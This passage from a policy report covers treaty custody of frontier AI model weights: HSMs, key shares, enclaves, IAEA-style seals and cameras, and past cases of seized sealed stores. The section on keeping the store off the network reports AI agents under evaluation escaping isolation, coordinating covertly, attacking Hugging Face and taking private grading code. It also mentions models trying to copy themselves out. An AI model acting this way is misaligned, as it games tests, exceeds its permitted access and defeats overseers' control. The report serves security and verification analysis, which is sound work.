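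A Level 2 device shows evidence of tampering, which helps only if an inspector looks at it before the thief has used the key. At Level 3 and above, the device automatically erases the key when it detects tampering, and AMD's *Physical Security* describes the erasure as immediate. If the holder of a key share expects a serious attack, the share belongs in a Level 4 device.

Erasure prevents theft but makes loss more likely. If opening the store takes five of seven shares, a saboteur could delete the model by setting off the sensors in three devices, without reading anything. Accidents can do the same. The sensors need power even in storage, so these devices often contain a battery, and some erase their keys when it runs out. Seven identical devices bought in the same month might all fail in the same year, so the states should buy from different makers and check the devices regularly. A share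 stored in a simple format in a guarded safe would avoid these failures.

NIST warns that meeting the standard is not enough to make a device secure. It lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of the attackers it has in mind, and aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. That is hard to achieve for model weights, because Gekker and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and a government could spend a great deal on breaking into an HSM. But one HSM would give it only one share. It would have to defeat five devices in five countries before the holders noticed and replaced the shares, and it would also need the encrypted file.

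### Keeping the store off the network

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, OpenAI says that five agents also ran commands on its own research computers that month and retrieved private grading code.

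A networked store of weights would depend on the kind of isolation that failed here. Its attackers could include patient human intruders and any capable models that the treaty leaves in use, working in large numbers and without rest. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed hidden in critical American networks for months or even years. Encryption would still protect the file, but an intruder could copy it in half an hour and then wait for the key to leak. Keeping the weights on an unplugged drive prevents copying over a network, and a vault that never runs the models has no reason to plug the drive in.

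Storage also prevents the model from trying to copy itself out, because a model can't act when it isn't running. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* counts such attempts as a form of insider threat, although its first version contains no measures specific to them. The risk returns if someone runs the model for an investigation.

### Running the model in an enclave

The hardware available today for supervised use is the trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is an isolated area of a processor meant to hide data and code from whoever operates the machine. Gekker and colleagues list versions from Intel, AMD and Amazon, and some Nvidia AI chips have a similar mode. Memory outside the enclave holds only encrypted data, but the security company Irregular explains that the model runs on unencrypted weights inside it.

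Attestation is meant to assure a distant key holder that an enclave is genuine before the holder sends it a key. The maker builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them. The key holder checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those of software it has approved.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of computing, published an open standard that uses attestation to control model weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how the Weight Custody Manifest works:

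1. A machine that wants to run the model asks a key broker, the service that controls the decryption key, for a single-use challenge.
2. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the model's builder requires it, produces signed evidence that ties the challenge to the software now running.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, and whether anyone has revoked them.
4. If everything meets the builder's conditions, the broker encrypts the key so that only that machine can use it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

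OPAQUE's standard protects the model from the customer, whereas most enclave products protect the customer's data from the company running the model. This makes the standard much closer to what a custodian needs. Treaty members could in principle sign the conditions in place of the builder, though OPAQUE designed the standard for companies that send their models to customers' servers. A builder can also withdraw access later, which would stop the broker from releasing the key again but would not recover weights that somebody had already extracted.

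OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration tests much less, because it runs the broker and the protected workload as one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. A separate suite of 91 checks uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of the AI chip. Anyone can therefore confirm that the protocol's logic works, but finding out whether the hardware works requires testing the actual machine.

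Even a complete test would leave what Pogorelec calls a "sharp" gap, because a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a sound chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand, and that the memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor. A company worried about remote hackers can tolerate these limits, but in a treaty vault, the host state would have the machine on its own territory for years, so physical attack is the main threat.

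### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose a device for this harder case. Their secure weight module would store the weights and run the model inside one tamper-resistant boundary, with these main parts:

- a store for the weights that can be written only once
- a separate memory for questions, intermediate results and answers, joined to the store by fixed pathways that carry no weights out
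- a processor that can do only the operations needed to run a model
- an independent monitor that raises a fault if the processor does anything else
- a hardened case that detects intrusion and erases its contents

An enclave shares a general-purpose chip with an operating system, drivers and dozens of other components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and no general instructions that an attacker could use to copy data. Its simpler design might also let engineers prove mathematically that it has certain security properties, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

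However, the module is far larger than an HSM. An HSM protects a few keys with a modest chip, while a 2-terabyte model fills the memory of 25 H100s. Either the protected boundary must enclose a whole rack, or the weights must travel between modules over encrypted links. The rack would also give off many kilowatts of heat, and an attacker could get in through any opening for air or coolant. NIST's retired draft listed probing through ventilation holes among the attacks that a Level 3 device should detect.

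The best available estimate is that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to 4 years to develop. Gekker and colleagues attribute this estimate to "leading firms". Counted from their paper's publication in July 2026, that range runs from early 2028 to mid-2030. The estimate covers only that part of the module, and they describe the complete module as probably several years from production. The experts who ranked it eighth in importance also expected it to take a lot of work: of the 20 projects whose scores the paper lists in full, only confidential computing scored lower on cost-effectiveness.

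Gekker and colleagues do mention international verification as a possible use. A treaty signed next year could not count on it.

### Answers that give the model away

Even a perfect module would have to return the model's answers, which someone could use to train another model to imitate it. Decades of research have shown which operations HSMs can safely offer to strangers. Gekker and colleagues say no equivalent research exists for AI models, and they treat leakage through answers as an open problem. They suggest hiding the model's written reasoning, returning less detail about the probabilities behind each word, adding noise, and watching for patterns of questions that suggest someone is trying to copy the model.

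Limiting how fast data can leave the hardware protects the weights from being copied much better than it protects the model's abilities from being distilled into another model. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that copying out a 70-billion-weight model at 5 kilobits per second would take over three years. At that speed, a 2-terabyte file would take about a century. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* relies on the same arithmetic and calls for hardware that caps the flow of data out of each enclave, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. But 5 kilobits per second is about 10 million words of plain English a day, which could be plenty for distillation.

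A custodian can avoid much of this by allowing little use. Accident investigators might need a few thousand answers, and a fixed quota would limit what anyone could learn from them far more tightly than a limit on output speed would. Individual answers could still be harmful, and if the model is in custody because it can design a pathogen, one page of output may be too much to release.

### How the vault compares with RAND's security levels

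The usual scale for weight security has five levels and comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts. The lowest level, SL1, stops only the most trivial attackers. The table shows the other four.

| Level | Attacks it should be able to stop | How it stores weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professional hackers | On servers only, with managed keys |
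| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | On dedicated devices under central control |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | In isolation, with hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | On a completely isolated network |

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". Much of the difficulty came from models in use, and RAND said further research was needed before companies could serve customers at SL5. It wanted all other weights kept in a completely disconnected setup. It also recommended developing HSM-like devices for machine learning, and the secure weight module develops that idea further.

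Two years later the outlook had improved. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for running models at SL5 and concludes that states or companies could build it now with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with data diodes (hardware that lets data travel in only one direction) and uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. Operators have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, which would be difficult for a company with millions of customers but might be acceptable to a custodian that runs a model a few times a year. The report still recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its conclusion is based on evidence about the components, not on a working data center.

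The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from March 2026, is more cautious about the chips. It aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years. Experts disagree about whether anything would stop such an attacker. Some whom RAND interviewed thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could significantly hinder the most capable states.

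RAND also expected SL5 to require help from the national security community, which for an American company means American agencies. But under a treaty, the vault has to keep out the host country's agencies too.

### Chips that someone has altered

The maker could alter a device before delivery, and the host could alter it afterward. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The standard also calls for AI chips to accept only firmware (their built-in control software) signed by the manufacturer. This keeps out hackers, but the manufacturer, or a government that can compel it, could still replace the software that enforces the other protections. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to trust a signed statement from the other country's chip that the other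 country's model was secure.

This distrust need not prevent storage, because states can combine devices that they trust separately. Each state can keep its key share in an HSM of its own choosing, so a backdoor in one product exposes one share. States can also encrypt the file twice. After the first machines encrypt it, a device from another supplier encrypts the result with a second key, which the states also divide. The second device never handles readable weights, and someone who smuggled out only the first key could not open the file. The SL5 standard applies the same principle to links between buildings, requiring two encryption devices in series from different suppliers.

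Nobody can run a model this way, because some chip has to hold the readable weights. If that chip has a backdoor, a secure chip next to it does not help.

Random selection would make it riskier to alter a chip. Suppose the host supplies 20 identical machines, and the other states choose one at random to run the model and take the other 19 apart. If the host altered one machine, that machine would have only a 5% chance of being chosen to run the model, and would otherwise be taken apart. If the host altered all 20, the examiners would be certain to receive altered machines. The method works only if the examiners can recognise the change. The SL5 standard recommends X-rays, analysis of materials and electrical tests, but all of these could miss a small addition among billions of transistors. If the maker built a backdoor into the original design, every machine would have it and there would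 be no clean one for comparison.

With joint manufacture, neither side could add anything to the design alone, because engineers from rival states would agree on the circuits and watch the factory make them. This is hard to imagine for a leading AI chip, since it would involve sharing technology that the United States is trying to keep from China. It is more plausible for simple devices such as an HSM or an output limiter, which could use older manufacturing methods with features large enough to inspect under a microscope. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly separates fast chips from small, simple security devices in its design for monitoring data centres. The design does not require mutually trusted chips and never relies on seals or signing keys as the only defence.

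For occasional use, the states could also avoid relying on any chip to withstand years of attack. As when checking a deposit, they could run the model in a sealed room while all sides watch, and then destroy the machines. This run would last a week. A backdoor could still collect the weights, but sending them out before the chips were destroyed would be very difficult. Inspectors could read each answer before it left the room. This would be too slow and wasteful for a commercial service, but an accident investigation needs only one such week, and the chips would cost far less than training the model did.

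## How does the IAEA keep stored nuclear material under seal, and what carries over to weights?

After the encrypted drives and key shares go into storage, inspectors must be able to tell, months or years later, whether anyone has touched them. The IAEA has done this with nuclear material since the 1960s, and much of its equipment would suit a vault of drives. But if a seal fails, inspectors can weigh uranium again to see whether any is missing, whereas no measurement of a file can show whether someone has copied it.

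### Measuring once and sealing the result

States that accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, have to report what nuclear material they hold and where. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains the routine. In outline:

1. The state declares its material and the design of its facilities.
2. Inspectors compare the buildings with the design and measure the material. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send small samples to a laboratory.
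3. They put seals on containers and equipment, and install cameras where material could leave.
4. When they come back, they check the seals and go through the images. If nobody has disturbed anything, the old measurements still hold, and the inspectors repeat only a few of them.

The agency calls this unbroken assurance about the material "continuity of knowledge". Without it, inspectors would have to re-establish the whole inventory, which an early article in the IAEA Bulletin calls "a very costly and time-consuming task".

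The IAEA's standard agreement with a state relies mainly on accounting for the material and uses seals and cameras as a supplement. The agreement that covers the European Union takes the same approach. According to *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), it has inspectors use seals and cameras so that they can concentrate their measurements at a few key points. The paper also notes that the European Commission may deal directly with the companies that run nuclear facilities, while the IAEA has to go through governments. A custodian of weights would probably want the Commission's arrangement, since private companies hold most of the leading models.

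The IAEA bases the timing of its checks partly on how fast someone could use diverted material. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect within one month the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a first bomb. Turning that uranium into metal weapon parts would take days to weeks, so monthly checks leave some chance of raising the alarm in time. But a thief with suitable chips could run a stolen model within hours of decrypting it. A vault for weights would therefore need devices that report an opening at once, with monthly visits as a backup.

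### How the seals and cameras work

Anyone with pliers can cut an IAEA seal, but an inspector will then find it cut. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to repair the seal, or fit a forged one, well enough to pass inspection. To make this difficult, seals have random features that are hard to reproduce, or electronics that record each opening.

| Seal | How it works | How inspectors check it |
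|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | A wire loop ends inside a copper and brass cap | Staff at headquarters compare marks inside the cap with earlier images |
| Field-verifiable seal | A loop closes in a body with a unique etched pattern | A reader examines the seal on site |
| COBRA | Closing the seal cuts some strands of an optical fibre cable at random | They shine light through the cable and compare the pattern with a photograph from installation |
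| Electronic seal | Light pulses run through a loop of optical fibre | They read a log of openings, on site or remotely |

The IAEA's *Small Device, Big Effect* dates the metal cap seal to the 1960s. The IAEA explains that inspectors have to break this seal and take it back to headquarters to check it, so they may not learn of a problem until they return to Vienna. The newer field-verifiable seal, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as aluminium and polycarbonate, avoids this delay. According to the IAEA, inspectors can use a reader to check it for tampering on the spot.

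Electronic seals suit weights best because they can show when they were opened, and inspectors can read them remotely. By mid-2025 the IAEA had installed its latest electronic seal in eight facilities in four states, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

Cameras record movements that a seal cannot, such as a crane lifting fuel out of a pond. The IAEA puts its newer cameras in tamper-indicating housings with long-lasting batteries, and protects the images with three layers of cryptography. The camera can use a secret key inside the housing to digitally sign each image and the time it was taken, so inspectors can detect an altered image or an old one presented as new. But the signature proves only that the camera took the picture. Someone could still hold a photograph of the room in front of the lens, so inspectors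 also have to check the camera's surroundings.

A camera that watches casks of spent reactor fuel can take a picture every few minutes, because moving a cask that weighs around a hundred tonnes takes hours. A person can pull out a drive in under a minute, so a vault for weights would need continuous video. Reviewing the footage should not take much labour, since nothing in the vault ought to move between visits. The IAEA already uses image-recognition software at seven Canadian facilities to speed up such reviews. By the end of 2024, it also had laser curtains at five facilities in four states. These detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask. A similar curtain could guard a rack of drives.

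The cameras need to send their images out, but the drives need no connection at all, so the two systems should share no cables or computers. A one-way link from the cameras would let inspectors watch the vault without giving an intruder a path into it.

### What the inspections cost

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the IAEA's figures for 2025. The agency verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, across 191 states.

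*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, 39% of the agency's operational regular budget. Training a single frontier model can cost that much. The agency also receives voluntary contributions, which in 2023 added €28 million to a regular verification budget of €162 million, according to the IAEA. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (IAEA, 2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets, and the agency relies heavily on outside support to develop new methods.

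A store of weights would add little to the IAEA's work. In 2023 the agency spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications, or about four and a half days each. At that rate, monthly visits to two vaults and seven places that hold key shares would take about 490 days a year, or about 3% of the 2023 total. Searching for undeclared copies would take far more work.

### When a seal fails

Seals and cameras can fail without any wrongdoing. A forklift tears a wire, a battery runs out, or somebody switches off the lights and the camera records only darkness. Inspectors cannot always tell such an accident from a theft.

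Seals are also easier to defeat than they look. Independent testers at American national laboratories have attacked many kinds of commercial seal and generally found that a practised person with ordinary tools could open and reclose most of them, often within minutes, and leave no trace visible in a routine check. Inspectors who knew how each seal could be attacked and what signs to look for were much better at detecting tampering. A custodian should therefore have hostile experts test its seals before relying on them, and train inspectors on the results.

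The IAEA uses pairs of devices that do not share a weakness. It says it uses about 2,000 COBRA seals a year and typically pairs them with metal caps. A forger who can reproduce the pattern of light in the fibre still has to reproduce the marks inside the metal cap. The agency has also approved a dual system of this kind for a dry storage facility in Brazil. As an illustration, if each device had a 1% chance of missing an intrusion and the two failed independently, both would miss it once in 10,000 times. The failures are not independent if one power cut can disable both devices or one bribed technician services both.

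When inspectors use two devices and one fails, they can usually keep relying on their old measurements. If both fail, they measure again. They can weigh containers, take new samples, and check spent fuel under water by the faint blue glow its radiation produces. In 2024–25 the IAEA authorised a partly autonomous robot to check spent fuel this way.

Spent fuel in dry storage is hard to measure again because it sits inside thick, closed casks, and opening one is slow and requires heavy shielding. The IAEA therefore depends much more on seals and cameras for these casks, and in Canada its inspectors also use laser mapping to verify the casks themselves. These stores are the closest nuclear parallel to a vault of weights. But if all the devices on a cask fail, inspectors can still open it as a last resort and look for missing fuel.

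### Correct declarations and complete ones

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a state declares 100 kilograms of uranium, shows inspectors all 100 and hides another 20 in a tunnel, its declaration is correct but incomplete. Even perfect seals on the 100 kilograms would not reveal the other 20.

For its first decades the IAEA concentrated on checking that what states declared was correct. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was regularly checking its declared material, and that some of the secret work had taken place at the same site as the inspections. The agency's board responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it report more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places. By mid-2025, 144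 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had such a protocol in force.

To check completeness, inspectors look for traces of work that a state has not declared. They wipe surfaces with cloth, and laboratories search the samples for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Analysts study satellite images and trade records. The agency draws what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only after a long evaluation. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) put the number of states with this conclusion at 75, with evaluations still under way for another 63 that had the necessary agreements.

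Inspectors have a chance of detecting a secret nuclear programme because making weapons material takes specialised equipment, large buildings and time. The IAEA estimates how long each possible route to a weapon would take a given state, and its shortest category covers anything up to two years. A developer, however, can make a hidden copy of a model in half an hour, and inspectors could not detect the copy by satellite or by sampling for particles.

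This is why an AI equivalent of the Additional Protocol would have to look mainly for computing hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are physical and therefore easier to control than data or algorithms. Inspectors with broad access rights could look for undeclared data centres and account for missing chips, but they would still miss a copy of the weights kept in a drawer.

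States with little or no nuclear material could sign a protocol that suspended both their duty to submit a first full report to the IAEA and the agency's right to check. Thirteen states still had the original version of this protocol in mid-2025, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. A similar exemption for states that have never trained a large model would be risky in a treaty on weights, because any such state could store a copy for somebody else on a single drive.

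### Nuclear material and weights compared

| Question | Nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by item or by weight | Only the copies they know about |
| Can someone copy it? | No | Yes, in under half an hour |
| Can inspectors measure it again? | Yes, with some error | Yes, exactly, using a hash |
| Does theft leave a shortage? | Yes | Not if the thief makes a copy |
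| Does it lose value? | Hardly, within a human lifetime | Often within months, but much more slowly if training stops everywhere |
| How soon could a thief use it? | After days to weeks of work, or longer | Within hours, given the key and enough chips |
| Does secret production or storage leave traces? | Production often does | Training does, but storage leaves almost none |

Inspectors can check weights more exactly than nuclear material, because comparing hashes would reveal even the smallest change. Nuclear measurements always have some error, and small errors add up in a plant that handles powders and liquids. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

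Weights are also easier to transport than nuclear material. Inspectors could carry an entire encrypted model in a suitcase and never let it out of their sight. The IAEA, by contrast, still lists tracking nuclear casks in transit without an inspector present among the capabilities it most needs help to develop.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. It finds that inspectors who work for an international body use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The paper proposes the same approach for an AI treaty, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspections as the backstop.

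They also see three weaknesses in the analogy. AI has so many harmless uses that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would quickly go out of date. And nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

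Sealed storage avoids much of this trouble. A file in a vault does not change, and checking a seal takes no knowledge of machine learning. Before the deposit, the states decide which models are dangerous. The custodian needs its expensive experts mainly to check that each file is the declared model and to supervise any later use.

### After a gap in surveillance

Suppose the cameras in a uranium store stop for a weekend and the inspectors find a broken seal on Monday. They weigh every container and test the contents. If the declared 100 kilograms are all there, nobody has taken any, and the inspectors can account for all of it, as they could before the cameras stopped. If they find only 92, they know they have to look for 8 kilograms. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported that when the IAEA was hoping to return to Iran in 2026, its first goal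 was to check whether its seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

Now suppose the store holds a drive with unencrypted weights. On Monday the inspectors compute the file's hash and it matches, so they know that nobody has altered or replaced the file. But the hash would also match if someone had spent half an hour over the weekend copying it. The inspectors can't tell from the drive whether this happened, because reading a file does not have to change it. A drive may keep a log of its activity, but a skilled thief could alter the log or read the memory chips directly.

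Each new measurement of the uranium resolves the doubt left by earlier gaps in monitoring, but doubt about the weights accumulates because a matching hash doesn't rule out a copy. If each gap carried a 2% chance that someone had copied the weights, the chance of at least one copy after ten gaps would be about 18%, however many hashes the inspectors had checked.

Surveillance of unencrypted weights would therefore have to be far more reliable than nuclear surveillance needs to be. The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems were available more than 99.9% of the time, a figure it calculates from the number of failures per use. That is ample when a few days of weighing can remedy a failure. But if a vault had a 0.1% chance of a surveillance gap in any month, the chance of at least one gap over thirty years would be about 30%. Two fully independent systems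 would reduce that to about 0.04%.

Remote devices can keep a record when inspectors can't travel. The IAEA says they have played a vital role in Ukraine, where the war has restricted its access to facilities. Even with this equipment, the agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because it could not verify some of the material the country had previously declared. For weights, a war near the vault could leave a period that no later visit would be able to verify.

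### Putting the strongest seals on the keys

Encryption makes most gaps in monitoring at the vault harmless, because a copy of the encrypted file is useless without enough key shares. Inspectors don't have to know whether anyone has copied the file, as long as they know that the shares are safe.

The strongest seals therefore belong on the key shares. Each share could lie in a metal container with both a fibre-optic and an electronic seal, inside a safe with its own camera. The container has to block X-rays as well as light, because a thief who could read the share through the wall would not need to break the seal. The camera must show the container but never the share, or its recordings would contain copies of the share. Uranium does not need these protections against being seen, because an image of it cannot be used to make a bomb.

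International seals on a state's own share would also discourage that state from misusing it. The other states could not stop it from opening the container in its own capital, but they would find out. If the electronic seal reported the opening immediately, the other states would have time to act before four more containers were opened.

When the seal on one key share fails, the holders can replace all seven shares, much like weighing nuclear material a second time. This removes the doubt about the failed seal as long as enough holders destroy their old shares. But every holder has to break its seals and handle its share to do this, so replacing the shares after every flat battery would create more chances for copying than it removed.

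This defence fails if someone obtains five shares before the others notice. A share is a small file, so stealing a copy leaves its hash unchanged, just as it would with the model. Five separate gaps in five countries are much less likely than one gap at a vault, but the drives still need good seals, because new shares or a new key would not protect an encrypted copy that the thief already had.

Seals would give little protection against several governments acting together. If five holders opened their containers on the same night, the alarms would alert the other two too late to save the key.

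Encryption also gives no protection while the weights are readable. They are readable before the deposit, when copies may already have left the developer's machines, and again during the check, the encryption and any supervised use. If the cameras failed in those later stages, the situation would be like the weekend with the unencrypted drive. Inspectors should have two independent sets of cameras running throughout, search everyone who leaves the room, and stop the work as soon as either set fails. If both sets failed, the inspectors could not restore their earlier confidence.

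## What has happened when a party wanted its sealed material back?

A seal can show other states that somebody has opened a container, but it can't keep the container shut. In North Korea and Croatia, a party broke into its own sealed store. In Iran, inspectors lost track of the material during a war and still don't know what happened to it. In Nepal, the weapons stayed in their containers until the two sides had settled what to do with them.

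| Case | Where the store was | What protected it | How soon outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2002 | On North Korean territory | IAEA seals, cameras and resident inspectors | The same day |
| Iran, from June 2025 | On Iranian territory, partly in tunnels | IAEA seals, cameras and visits | They knew at once that they had lost track, but still don't know where the uranium is |
| Croatia, 1993 | In areas held by Serb forces | Two locks, with the UN holding one key | Within days |
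| Nepal, 2007–2012 | In Maoist camps | One lock, a camera and a siren, with the Maoists holding the key | Nobody raided the store |

### North Korea cuts the seals

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea stopped its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed on site to monitor the freeze. The most dangerous items there were more than 8,000 spent fuel rods in a pond, which contained "a significant amount of plutonium" according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002).

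The deal began to collapse in October 2002, when the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. On 12 December, North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and threatened to remove them itself if the agency was slow. Two days later it said the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States, and invited the inspectors to collect their equipment. The IAEA asked for talks and later sent a list of the devices that had to stay, which North Korea ignored. It cut most of the seals at the reactor on 21 December and all the seals at the pond the next day. By 24 December it had also disabled the equipment at the plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel.

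The inspectors were there and told Vienna the same day, but this quick detection changed very little. By 26 December, North Korea was moving fresh fuel into the reactor, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. The last inspectors left on 31 December, and the IAEA says they took the cut metal seals home. On 6 January the agency's board condemned the move, and its director general warned of a report to the UN Security Council that could lead to sanctions, PBS (2003) reported. Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said later that year that it had extracted the plutonium from the rods, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test.

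### Iran and the missing measurements

Iran cut back IAEA monitoring in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying its Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of the workshops where it makes centrifuges. Some cameras stayed on, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised it, Iran had 27 of the agency's cameras removed. Inspectors could still measure the declared uranium, but they could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had for enriching more of it.

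Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that, as the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA it had already taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and material and would explain them in due time. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections could restart, but Iran declared the agreement over ten weeks later, on the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran.

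The IAEA's June 2026 report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that portion, and the rest is an estimate based partly on operating records. The agency says it can give no information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts, and it describes its loss of continuity of knowledge as a matter of the utmost urgency.

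Inspectors would normally check uranium of this kind every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months. They had returned to some undamaged sites after the June 2025 war, then stopped again when the United States and Israel launched new strikes in February 2026. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported that they had since inspected only the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September. The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the 60% uranium is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. They may well be right, but they are judging without measurements. Satellite images from February 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

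The IAEA's latest report, from November 2026, also covers an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. They still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Outside pressure has not brought the inspectors back to the bombed sites. In September 2025 the Security Council reinstated six resolutions that require Iran to suspend enrichment, as France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States recalled in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). A year later the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that new penalties are unlikely because Russia and China can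 veto them. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the same four governments were still pressing Iran on 19 November to let inspectors into the bombed sites.

Iran says it is refusing because it can't discuss inspections while the United States threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. Liechtenstein reports that Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and has asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. Whatever Iran's real motives, an inspector's list of what is stored where would also be useful to an air force, so a state that expects an attack has a reason to move its material and not say where.

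### Croatia and the double lock

The UN peace plan of early 1992 turned the Serb-held parts of Croatia into protected areas. The Yugoslav army was to leave, local Serb forces were to demobilise, and UN peacekeepers were to protect the population. The Serbs put tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons into depots with two locks. The peacekeepers held one key and the local Serb authorities held the other, so neither could unlock a depot alone.

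On 22 January 1993 the Croatian army attacked in and around the southern protected area. Serb forces broke into some of the depots and took their weapons back. On 25 January the Security Council, in resolution 802, demanded that Croatia withdraw and that the Serbs return the weapons. The stores were never fully restored, and in 1995 Croatia retook most of the Serb-held territory by force.

The Serbs had given up their weapons in return for protection, but the lightly armed peacekeepers could neither stop the Croatian attack nor keep the Serbs out of the depots. Croatia started the breakdown, although the stored weapons belonged to the Serbs. A depositor of model weights might likewise take them back if it discovered that a rival was secretly training a better model.

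Stronger forces helped in neighbouring Bosnia, but only for a time. When Bosnian Serbs took heavy weapons from a UN collection site near Sarajevo in August 1994, NATO aircraft attacked one of their vehicles, and the Serbs returned the weapons. In May 1995 they removed weapons again, and after NATO bombed an ammunition depot, they took more than 300 peacekeepers hostage.

### Nepal, where the Maoists kept the keys

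Nepal's ten-year civil war ended with a peace agreement in November 2006. Maoist fighters moved into camps and locked their weapons in shipping containers. Each container had a camera and a siren, and UN monitors registered the contents. But the Maoists kept the keys, and the monitors were unarmed and numbered fewer than 200. The government's army stored the same number of its own weapons under similar monitoring.

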